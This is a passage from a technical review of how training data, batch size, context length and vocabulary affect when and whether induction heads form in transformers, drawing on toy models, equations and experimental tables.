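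Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reached a similar result by another method. They estimated how a small extra weight on each token would change the loss landscape around each head of a language model with 3 million parameters. One pattern in these estimated changes linked the induction circuit to tokens that continue a repeated sequence. The circuit formed sooner when these tokens were given more weight during training, and later or not at all when they were given less.

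### How a steady influence produces a sudden change

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that removing the most influential samples only delayed the induction heads, which eventually reached about the same strength as in the other runs. The influential samples were also spread evenly through training. The paper concludes from these two findings that the influence accumulates steadily, and that the phase change begins once the model has seen a critical number of tokens.

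The toy circuit made of three numbers behaves in the same way without any special threshold, although the data push equally hard throughout. If $k$ is the strength of the push, its equation becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k s^2$$

From a starting value of 0.01, the wait is $100/k$, where $k$ is the strength of the push. At $k = 1$, the wait is 100. Removing the samples that supply half the push doubles the wait to 200, but the drop at the end is still abrupt. Strengthening the push by 20% instead shortens the wait to about 83.

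The comparison also explains why the heads kept developing when the researchers masked a random 95% of samples. Random masking makes the gradient noisier but doesn't change its average direction, whereas removing the most repetitive samples changes the average gradient.

### Taking away the reward for copying

If repetition in the training text causes induction heads to form, a model that gains nothing from copying should not form them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using a model with a billion parameters trained on about 42 billion tokens of the Pile. They left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the same context, which excluded 31.7% of positions. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

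The method makes copying useless and also discourages it, because the loss still includes repeated tokens that have a *new* successor. Copying gives the wrong answer for these tokens, so the reliability in effect falls to zero.

| | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
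| Average accuracy on 34 tasks that do not require copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The phase change disappeared as well. The one strong head developed gradually over 1,800 steps. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the repeated token. In a control run, Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of positions at random. That model still reached 93.5% on repeated random tokens, so the reduction in training data alone does not explain the loss of copying.

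Some prefix matching remained, perhaps because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some randomly initialised heads therefore have a slight tendency to match prefixes before training.

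The last two rows of the table cover a different kind of in-context learning. A typical task shows a few countries with their capitals and then asks for the capital of another country. The model has to work out the relation from the examples, but the answer need not appear among them. HAPAX did about as well as ordinary training on these tasks, and better when the correct answer was never among the examples. The ability appeared at about the same time with both. The better result may be partly because the HAPAX model had learned not to copy, since copying was always a mistake in that test.

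These results weaken the idea that induction heads enable in-context learning in general. The main comparison used one random seed, although two further seeds and a larger model gave similar results. Accuracy was also low on many tasks (4–6% for translating words), so results from a model of this size may not apply to harder tasks.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the samples that strengthened or weakened induction heads moved a model's in-context learning score in the same direction, and the researchers take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But that score compares the loss late in a passage with the loss near its beginning, and Şahin and colleagues found that such scores mostly reflect copying. When they counted only tokens that a model could not predict by copying, the sudden improvement in the score disappeared, even under ordinary training. The two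 results are compatible if repetitive data produce induction heads and those heads account for most of what the usual score measures.

Godey and Artzi reduced the need for induction heads without discouraging copying, by giving their models a separate output component that can point to an earlier token and copy it directly. These models predicted text better but relied on fewer induction heads. This would be expected if induction heads form because they remove a particular part of the loss, since the new component had already removed some of it.

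### Adding repetition

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) did the reverse and added extra copying to natural text. Each snippet they added was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again, which gives a frequency of about 0.5 and a reliability of 0.95. At the start of training, half of the natural passages had a snippet before them, and this share then fell steadily to zero. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and each was trained for the same number of steps with snippets as without.

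In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and these were two or three layers earlier in the network. Sabry and Belz examined only the finished models, so this does not show that the heads formed earlier in training. In the largest size, fewer of the strongest heads showed some induction with the snippets (6) than with natural text alone (12).

Performance did not improve consistently at any size. Results on standard benchmarks were almost the same, and on simple tasks learned from examples, the largest model did best without snippets. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting natural text. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. The increase may be partly because the snippets displaced natural text.

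Other models were trained on snippets whose second half was reversed, so that after A B C the model should continue C B A. They developed hardly any heads for copying backwards, probably because a transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The representation of B therefore contains no information about the C that follows, so no later head can find B by searching for "the token before C". It would have to attend to the earlier C instead and read the information about B that a previous-token head had written there.

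Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads from each finished model and repeated the simple tasks. Among the largest models, performance fell by 19.5% in the one trained only on natural text and by 14.5% in the one trained with forward copies. They conclude that the snippets created induction heads that the model did not depend on. The difference is modest and the test is noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model trained on natural text improved its performance by 17%. But models trained with snippets lost less in all three sizes, so having more visible induction heads does not reliably mean that a model uses them more.

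## When data favour copying from context over memorising or using positions

Even when copying would help a model predict repeated text, the model may be able to predict it in another way. If "Dursley" follows "Mrs" throughout the training data, the model can store the pair in its weights. If the earlier occurrence is always in the same place, the model can attend to that place without comparing any tokens. All three solutions can reach nearly the same training loss, and their predictions differ clearly only on text that breaks the pattern, such as text with a new surname or a shifted position, so the training loss is a poor guide to which one a model has learned. The data affect how quickly each solution forms and, in a long enough run, which one lasts.

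### Labels that a model can copy or remember

Much of the research on this choice builds on a task from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). The task uses Omniglot characters again, but each class of character keeps the same label throughout training. The clamping experiments reassigned labels for each sequence, so there was nothing to memorise. Each sequence in this task contains eight labelled characters followed by a ninth, the query, whose label the model has to give.

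In "bursty" sequences, the query's class and one other class each occur three times among the eight context characters, so the model cannot find the right label just by choosing the most common one. The remaining sequences draw every character at random, usually from 1,600 classes, so the query's class is almost never among the eight.

A bursty sequence rewards copying and memorising equally. Chan and colleagues separated the two with special test sequences:

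- **In-context learning:** the model sees four drawings each of two classes that were not in the training data, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. It has nothing to remember, so it must use the context. Guessing between the two labels gives 50%.
- **In-weights learning:** the classes and labels are those used in training, but the query's class is absent from the context. Copying is useless, and guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries.

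They trained a 12-layer transformer on different versions of the data:

| Change to the training data | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| more bursty sequences | better | worse |
| more classes (from 100 to 12,800) | better | worse |
| more variation between drawings of one class | better | worse |
| more unequal class frequencies | worse | better for common classes |

More classes also mean fewer examples of each, but this only partly explains the effect, because a model with 1,600 classes still memorised much more slowly when compared at the same number of examples per class. The effect of variation surprised Chan and colleagues, because varied drawings make characters harder to match as well as to memorise, though they evidently hinder memorising more.

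In-context learning also improved when they gave each class several possible labels but used only one of them within each sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a text.

Most of these models learned to copy or to memorise, but not both. The exception was trained on a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the $x$th most common class is proportional to $1/x^{s}$. With 12,800 classes and $s = 1$, the ten most common classes supply about 29% of the characters. The model memorised those ten and still copied labels for new classes. With $s = 2$, the ten supply about 94%, so the model could memorise nearly all of the data. English word frequencies roughly follow $s = 1$, but Chan and colleagues treat the match as a coincidence and expect the best value of $s$ to depend on the training set-up.

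Recurrent networks of the same size never rose above chance on the in-context test, so suitable data alone are not enough for in-context learning. The tests also measure only behaviour, and a 12-layer transformer could copy labels in more than one way.

### A race between two solutions

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a network small enough to inspect. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that chooses among 32 labels. The items are random vectors grouped into classes, with noise added to each item. In-context learning appeared abruptly, just as each label began to attend to its own item in the first layer and the query began to attend to the correct label in the second. Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a model of an induction head with only two adjustable parameters. In-context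 learning depended on the data in the same way in this simplified network, which is good evidence that an induction head performs it in this task.

Reddy suggests that the induction head and the MLP learn independently, at different speeds, until one has removed most of the loss, leaving little gradient for the other. More classes or noisier items slow the MLP down, while more examples of the query's class in the context speed up the head. In a Zipfian distribution, the MLP soon learns the common classes, but the many rare ones keep the loss high enough for the head to form. Once the head works, memorising stops. With a steeper distribution, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss for the head to form. Musat and colleagues also prove that the data matter within their low-dimensional theory, for tasks in which common tokens have fixed partners and rare tokens have none.

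Copying and memorising compete in this way only if each can remove nearly all the loss. When some training sequences lacked the query's class, Reddy's network always ended up memorising, because copying cannot solve those sequences. In most of Chan and colleagues' experiments, 10% of the sequences also lacked the query's class, but the models still learned to copy, probably because training stopped earlier. In some of their runs, in-context learning was already declining when training ended.

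Reddy's network learned both to copy labels from the context and to memorise them when the data required both, for example when some sequences used entirely new classes and others had a query whose class was missing from the context.

### Reddy's three-parameter model

To explain why the head appears abruptly, Reddy reduced the network to three numbers:

- $\beta_1$ is how strongly a label attends to the item before it in the first layer.
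- $\alpha$ is how strongly the query matches that copied item in the second layer.
- $\xi$ is how well the classifier turns a label it receives into the right output.

(The letters are Reddy's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ had other meanings in the item–label proof.) With $N$ pairs in the context and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

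$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+N}$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, $z'$ is its lead over labels outside the context, and $y$ is the query's attention score for the correct label.

With $N = 8$ and $L = 32$, the loss is $\log 32 \approx 3.47$ when all three numbers are zero, and only $\xi$ has a nonzero gradient (about 0.04). As $\xi$ grows, the classifier learns to rule out the 24 labels missing from the context, and the loss falls slowly towards $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, the loss from guessing uniformly among the other eight.

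Meanwhile, a larger $\xi$ makes attention more valuable. Near $y = 0$, a small increase in $y$ raises $z$ by $\xi/17$ times that increase, which is little at $\xi = 1$ but about threefold at $\xi = 50$. $\alpha$ then grows quickly, and $\beta_1$, which has no gradient while $\alpha$ is zero, follows. Reddy describes this as the loss going over a cliff. The order is again output, second layer, first layer.

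The slow phase depends on having more possible labels than the context contains. If $L = N$, every label is always present, so there are no absent labels to rule out. The gradient of $\xi$ at the start is then zero, and the starting point becomes a saddle. With eight labels and eight pairs, only two of six runs learned to copy, and the other four slowly settled on a worse solution.

The simpler prediction therefore helps the circuit form here, whereas counting tokens seemed to delay it in Edelman and colleagues' Markov task. This may be because the Markov sequences still gave the circuit a weak signal when counting was useless, but setting $L = N$ removes the only gradient at Reddy's starting point. Many language models might not need this slow phase because, as Reddy points out, they often use the same matrix to read and predict tokens, which would make $\xi$ large from the start.

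### How many associations a model can memorise

The Markov task allows a similar choice if the sequences come from a fixed set of $K$ transition tables. The model can count pairs in each sequence with an induction head, or it can store all $K$ tables and use the context only to recognise which one applies. Recognising a table takes fewer tokens than estimating one, so memorising gives better predictions on the training data if the model can do it.

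Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on different numbers of tables, each with ten states, and found two thresholds, $K_1^*$ and $K_2^*$:

| Number of tables | What the model learns after counting tokens |
|---|---|
| below $K_1^*$ | it memorises the tables and forms no induction head |
| between $K_1^*$ and $K_2^*$ | an induction head forms, then gives way to memorising |
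| above $K_2^*$ | an induction head forms and stays |

Like Reddy, they attribute the lower threshold to a race between storing the tables and forming the head, which take equally long at that threshold. Storing more tables takes longer, while the time at which the head forms does not depend on $K$ once $K$ exceeds $K_1^*$.

The upper threshold, $K_2^*$, seems to be a limit on what the model can store and retrieve. Between the thresholds, the head lasted for a time roughly proportional to $1/(K_2^* - K)^2$, so halving the distance to $K_2^*$ made it last about four times as long. The claim that the head stays forever above $K_2^*$ is extrapolated from this pattern. Gibson and colleagues support it by noting that models above the threshold could not reliably retrieve any of the tables.

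### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that copying can also fade even when it is sufficient for the task. They made every training sequence bursty and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times longer than Chan and colleagues had. In-context learning rose to a peak and then disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer could not have detected the disappearance from the loss curve.

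Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. With more classes, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. With more drawings per class, it also peaked higher but declined faster, so variation that helps copying emerge does not necessarily help it last. When the total was fixed at 256,000 character–label pairs, 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each preserved in-context learning much better than 1,600 classes with 160 drawings each. A Zipfian distribution with $s = 1$ greatly delayed both the peak and the decline, and with $s = 2$ in-context learning never appeared.

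The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With enough of it, in-context learning no longer declined during the run, and in-weights learning faded instead. Singh and colleagues infer that copying needs smaller weights overall than memorising thousands of pairs. Penalty strengths above 0.0001 made in-context learning fade again, and memorising did not replace it.

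Penalising only the MLPs or only the image encoder helped preserve in-context learning, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Researchers often find stored facts in MLPs, so this suggests that in-context learning fades because memorising displaces it. Wider models also kept in-context learning for longer. Extra width helped models whose data required memorising, but did not consistently help those whose data required copying. Singh and colleagues therefore think that width helps by giving copying and memorising more room to coexist.

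Reddy saw no fading, but that network was much smaller, and its items had fresh noise added each time instead of coming from a fixed set of drawings. Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models, and in-context learning still faded, but the task kept its artificial pairs of items and labels, and they did not test a full language model either. A different group, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analysed a model with a gate that selects between copying and memorising, and derived conditions under which in-context learning appears and later disappears. They also fine-tuned a large language model on different collections of prompts and produced both kinds of behaviour. This tests behaviour after fine-tuning and does not establish that induction heads fade in ordinary pretraining.

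### Competing solutions with shared parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why copying appears at all if memorising wins in the end. Their explanation, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, comes from a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each sequence has two labelled characters and a query from one of their classes, with 12,800 classes in all.

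The solution that replaced copying turned out to be a hybrid. The model remembered which label belongs to the query, but it could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong character. The following tests distinguish the two solutions, with only the two labels in the context counted as possible answers:

| What the context contains | Accuracy if the model copies | Accuracy if it uses the hybrid |
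|---|---|---|
| both characters, with the new labels 0 and 1 | 100% | 50% |
| the query's usual label, but not its class | 50% | 100% |
| both characters, with their usual labels swapped | 100% | 0% |

Copying dominated at first. The two solutions coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then the hybrid became dominant. By the end, the model scored 98.7% on the second test. It barely beat chance when the right label was missing from the context, so there was almost no pure in-weights learning.

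The second-layer heads hardly changed during the takeover. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, checkpoints from after the initial phase change behaved almost as before. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token, as an induction circuit requires, to attending to the current token. The former induction heads still found a label and copied it to the output, but they now found it by a stored association.

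Sharing these heads seems to help copying emerge. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only copying worked, the network got stuck on a plateau. It learned quickly if they gave it the trained second layer from an ordinary run. That layer had once been part of a copying circuit, so they repeated the test with second layers from a run in which copying had never been useful. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences still worked, but earlier and later ones did not. The slow growth of the hybrid can therefore supply parts that the induction circuit needs, if they have not yet become too specialised.

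Their mathematical model extends the toy circuit $abc$. Written with single numbers in place of their vectors, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left((1-abc)^2 + \mu\right)(1-dbc)^2 + \kappa a^2 d^2$$

Both solutions use $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer. Copying also needs $a$, and the hybrid also needs $d$. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$ in the first layer. With $\mu = \kappa = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 when copying alone is complete and zero when the hybrid alone is complete. Singh and colleagues made $d$ a longer vector than $a$ so that it would be slower to learn. In their simulation, copying therefore came first, then faded as $d$ grew.

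If $\mu = 0$, copying is just as good as the hybrid, so it should not fade. To test this, they made copying more accurate by making the query identical to the matching drawing in the context. The two drawings had usually differed, which made the match imperfect. With identical drawings, copying lasted, and it also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer model. Each class still had 20 drawings, so memorising was no easier than before.

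This also resolves an apparent conflict over whether variation favours copying. Varying the drawings across the training data slows memorising, while keeping them identical within a sequence makes copying exact. In text, a repeated token is always identical, which may be one reason the induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models lasted, although nobody has tested this in those models. The experiment with LLaMA embeddings does not settle this, because it grouped different tokens into one class.

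The part that the solutions share depends on the task. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov models, the finished memorising circuit also uses a head that attends to the previous state, because pairs of states help to identify the table. The solutions therefore share the first layer and differ in the second.

### Copying from the middle of the sequence

A positional shortcut does not require memorising particular tokens. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse a task in which the shortcut works perfectly during training. Each sequence consists of $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger, an output token, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and the same trigger again. The model must then repeat the output token.

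The second trigger is at position $2\ell + 3$ and the output token is at $\ell + 2$, which is always the middle of the sequence. With $\ell = 3$, for example, a model at position 9 can simply copy from position 5. If the gaps are unequal, with one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five after the output token, the second trigger is still at position 9 but the output token is at position 3. The shortcut then copies an irrelevant token from position 5, while an induction head still copies the right one.

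Kawata and colleagues prove that the choice depends on the distribution of gaps. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of a gap of length $\ell$, their max-sum ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}$$

The formula compares two signals in the gradient. Attention is uniform at the start, so the correct token gets a share of attention roughly proportional to $1/\ell$. Every sequence strengthens the rule "attend to the token after this trigger", and the sum in the denominator is that rule's total signal. A positional rule such as "from position 9, attend to position 5" gets a signal only from sequences with that gap, and the numerator is the signal for the strongest such rule.

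| Gaps in the training data | Signal for the induction head | Strongest positional signal | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 10 to 19, equally likely | 0.072 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 1 to 10, equally likely | 0.293 | 0.100 | 0.34 |
| 100 to 109, equally likely | 0.0096 | 0.0010 | 0.10 |

If there are several possible triggers, each needs its own association, so the induction signal is divided among them. The positional signal is not divided, because the same positional rules apply to all triggers. The model should therefore learn an induction head rather than positional rules when $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, where $N_{\text{trg}}$ is the number of triggers. Ignoring constants, gaps of 10 to 19 would be varied enough for five triggers ($0.14 < 0.2$) but not for ten ($0.14 > 0.1$). Kawata and colleagues prove that the trained model handles all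 unequal gaps when $R$ is below one value of this order, and fails on some of them when $R$ is above another.

Short gaps are a problem because they give strong positional signals. With ten triggers and equally likely gaps starting at 1, it would take more than 12,000 gap lengths to bring $R$ down to 0.1. If the gaps started at 10 instead, the lengths from 10 to 26 would be enough. If the compute needed for a sequence grows with the square of its length, the option that needs the least compute is to use gaps of 1 to 10 and make each one's probability proportional to its length. Every positional signal is then equally weak, and $R$ is exactly 0.1.

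The proof does not cover how the previous-token head forms, which is half of the circuit. Its transformer has a single layer and does not need that head, because each input vector already contains the identity of the previous token. Training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix and one on the attention matrix, both starting from zero. The result shows which rule these first steps strengthen more, but further training might change that.

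Experiments suggest that the effect does not depend on these simplifications. Kawata and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with MLPs, using AdamW to update all its weights simultaneously. A wider range of gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced copying from the middle, although the transition was less sharp than in the theory. These models had one possible trigger and numbered positions from the start of the sequence. Other ways of representing position may allow different shortcuts, which Kawata and colleagues leave to future work.

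### Repetition within sequences and variety between them

These results need not contradict the evidence from natural text, where repetitive samples made induction heads form sooner, because repetition within a sequence has a different effect from repetition across sequences. Copying becomes useful when an item recurs within a sequence, but memorising and positional shortcuts also become easier when the same pairs or distances recur from one sequence to the next. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the data that favoured copying most had a lot of repetition within sequences and many classes across them.

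Variety can still make the induction head form later. In the table of gaps, replacing a fixed gap of 10 with gaps of 10 to 19 weakens the induction head's signal by 28% and the strongest positional signal by 90%. The induction head should therefore form later, but it gains an advantage over the positional shortcut. More classes of character have a similar effect. They delayed the circuit in the clamping experiments because matching became harder, and *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also reports a longer wait with a larger vocabulary. In Chan and colleagues' task, where the model could also memorise, more classes favoured copying because they hindered memorising even more than copying.

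Some kinds of variety make memorising harder without delaying the induction head. For example, adding transition tables to Gibson and colleagues' task gives the model more to memorise, but the induction head still has only ten states to match.

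## What sets the moment of formation: batch size, context length and vocabulary

Published estimates of when induction heads form range from 64 million training tokens to about 5 billion. Much of this spread comes from two settings that engineers choose before training. The batch size $B$ is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context length $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads begin to form after roughly

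$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator about 205, which gives 2,800 updates. Each update uses 16,384 tokens, so the model has read about 46 million tokens by then. Pythia models train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time. For them the law gives only 390 updates, but 820 million tokens.

### How well the law fits

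Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models. Fifteen were two-layer models with 50 million parameters, in which they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 at a context length of 1,024, and the context length from 32 to 2,048 at a batch size of 16. Fourteen more had 125 or 350 million parameters, and the other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the moment of formation. The law therefore gives the time when the score starts to rise, while the heads are still weak.

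The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the law's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$. $B$ and $C$ are known in advance, and their product ranges from about 500 to 2 million. A stricter test fits the law to 28 of the models and predicts the number of updates for the other seven. In five such tests, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

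Most settings had a single random seed. Six had three seeds, and formation times typically varied by only 2–16% between them:

| Batch size | Context length | Measured updates | Updates by the law | Measured tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
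| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The law is within 40% in every row, but its errors are not random. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should save 35% of the updates, and it saved only 11%. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should save 40%, and it saved 16%. The benefit of larger settings seems to run out, which a power law cannot express. (The last two rows are rough, because checkpoints beyond 100 million tokens were 100 million tokens apart.)

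The exponents also depend on the choice of models and measure. Fitting only these six settings gives a batch size exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.37. When Aoyama and colleagues used recall accuracy to date formation, the exponents were 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context length. The direction of both effects is secure, but the exponents are not reliable to two decimal places.

### Why larger batches take fewer updates but more tokens

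By the law, doubling the batch size saves 23% of the updates but costs 55% more tokens. The reason is noise. Each update relies on a gradient estimated from one batch, and the variance of that estimate is proportional to $1/B$. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this implies for the cost of reaching a given level of performance. With a fixed batch size, their result amounts to

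$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of updates, $E$ is the number of training examples, and $B_{\text{crit}}$ is called the critical batch size. Far below it, doubling the batch halves the number of updates and costs no extra data. Far above it, the gradient is already accurate, so doubling the batch saves almost no updates and nearly doubles the data.

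The measured values follow this curve fairly well. With $S_{\min} = 735$ and a critical batch size of 54 sequences, the curve matches the rows for batches of 16 and 512 at a context of 1,024. For a batch of 128 it gives 1,045 updates, which is closer to the measured 970 than the law's 1,300. But three points are a weak test of a formula with two free parameters.

A similar batch size, 64, gave the lowest final validation loss when Aoyama and colleagues trained models on a billion tokens with a context length of 1,024. Larger batches still made the heads form after fewer updates, but the final loss was higher. Early formation is therefore not a reliable sign of efficient training.

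McCandlish and colleagues assume the best learning rate for each batch size, which rises with the batch size. Aoyama and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0005 throughout, so they could not benefit fully from the less noisy gradients of larger batches. A larger batch would still help under Adam at a fixed learning rate. When noise dominates the gradient, the gradient size by which Adam divides each step falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the batch size, so the useful part of the step grows as $\sqrt{B}$. This would give an exponent of about ½ for small batches and less for large ones, which roughly matches the fits.

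Induction heads also form at a time when large batches are especially wasteful. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly measured the critical batch size in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They continued training from saved checkpoints with several batch sizes and looked for the largest one that did not harm the loss. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. Based on this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with small batches first and larger ones later, and it reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43% fewer updates.

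The method Merrill and colleagues used is too coarse to follow the formation of a single circuit, since each continuation lasted 2 billion tokens. They also found that the noise measure proposed by McCandlish and colleagues underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so the shape of the trade-off is more reliable than any particular value calculated from gradient noise.

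### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues dropped model size from their law because its exponent was only −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. A model a hundred times larger could therefore need anything from 45% fewer updates to 78% more, so the data rule out a large effect but not a moderate one.

The six Pythia models should give the cleanest comparison because they share their batch size and context length. But their checkpoints near the predicted time are at 256, 512 and 1,000 updates, so a difference of less than about twofold would be hard to see.

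Two studies of training loss found that model size has little influence on the effect of batch size. Merrill and colleagues found similar curves for the critical batch size in both of their models. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the relation between batch size and the number of steps needed to reach a target loss hardly changes with model size, but does change with the amount of training data. Neither study examined induction heads.

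Among the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, the larger ones learned to continue a repeated string earlier on average, which seems to contradict the law. The measures differ, since Baherwani and colleagues required the correct token to be the model's top prediction on a particular string, while the law predicts when the first rise in a single head occurs. But that difference can't be the whole explanation, because Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size even when they measured recall accuracy. More likely, continuing that string takes several heads working together, not just the first weak induction heads, and larger models have more heads.

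### Finding one relevant token among many

The law is a fit to measurements and does not explain why context length matters. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet and colleagues derived the length of the plateau for nearly the simplest possible case, in which one attention layer must find one relevant token.

Each sequence has $T$ random tokens, each a vector of dimension $d$. The correct output is a fixed matrix $W^*$ applied to the last token, so the other $T-1$ are distractors. The model computes

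$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

and has to learn both the matrix $W$ and the attention scores $a$. The scores belong to positions and ignore what the tokens contain, which makes this much easier than the matching in an induction head.

If the model starts with uniform attention and $W = 0$, two numbers describe all of training. The first, $w$, measures how far $W$ has grown in the direction of $W^*$. The second, $\Delta a$, is the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the others. The relevant token's share of the attention is then

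$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta a}}$$

and under gradient flow the two numbers change as follows:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \alpha s - (1-\alpha)\,n, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,w\,(s + n)$$

$$s = \frac{\sqrt d - \alpha w}{d}, \qquad n = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,w}{d(T-1)}$$

Here $s$ is the signal from the relevant token and $n$ is the noise from the distractors. The distractors hold $w$ back, because a larger $W$ also amplifies their noise. They increase $\Delta a$ slightly, because attending less to them removes some of that noise.

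At the start, $w$ is zero, so $\Delta a$ has no gradient, because attending to the right token doesn't help until the model can use it. The matrix can start learning, but only at a rate of $1/(T\sqrt d)$, because the relevant token gets $1/T$ of the attention. As $w$ grows, attention begins to sharpen, which in turn strengthens the signal for $w$. The toy circuit $abc$ has the same kind of feedback, but here the plateau comes from diluted attention and doesn't require small random starting weights.

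A short calculation gives the wait. While $\alpha$ is small, it is about $e^{\Delta a}/T$, and the distractor terms matter little. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $d\Delta a/dw \approx w$, so $\Delta a \approx w^2/2$, and therefore

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{e^{w^2/2}}{T\sqrt d}$$

This accelerates so strongly that $w$ would become infinite after a time of

$$T\sqrt d \int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw \approx 1.25\,T\sqrt d$$

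In the full equations, it levels off instead. With $T = 4{,}096$ and $d = 64$, the wait is about 41,000 units of time. Two-thirds of the way through, $w$ has reached 1, but attention to the relevant token has risen only from 0.024% to 0.040%.

Zucchet and colleagues use a different approximation, which treats the equations as linear near the starting point. For the time at which the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$, it gives

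$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\, T\sqrt d\right)$$

This estimate also contains the factor $T\sqrt d$, with an extra logarithm. It describes the beginning of the plateau well but overestimates its full length because it leaves out the exponential growth of attention. In the same example, it gives 178,000 units for the loss to fall by 80%, while a power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives about 44,000.

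### Measured waiting times

They then measured the plateau in increasingly realistic settings. In the formulas below, $m$ is the number of times the relevant token occurs in the sequence.

| Setting | Length of the plateau |
|---|---|
| the model above, gradient flow | $1.51\, T^{0.99}\, m^{-0.99}\, d^{0.49}$ |
| two-layer transformer, same kind of task, Adam | $0.76\, T^{0.80}\, m^{-0.80}\, d^{1.29}$ |
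| four-layer transformer, associative recall, Adam | $0.55\, N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$ |

The first row is in units of gradient-flow time and the others are in training steps, so only the exponents are comparable. In the second row, the relevant token was at a random position and carried a marker that the transformer had to learn to look for.

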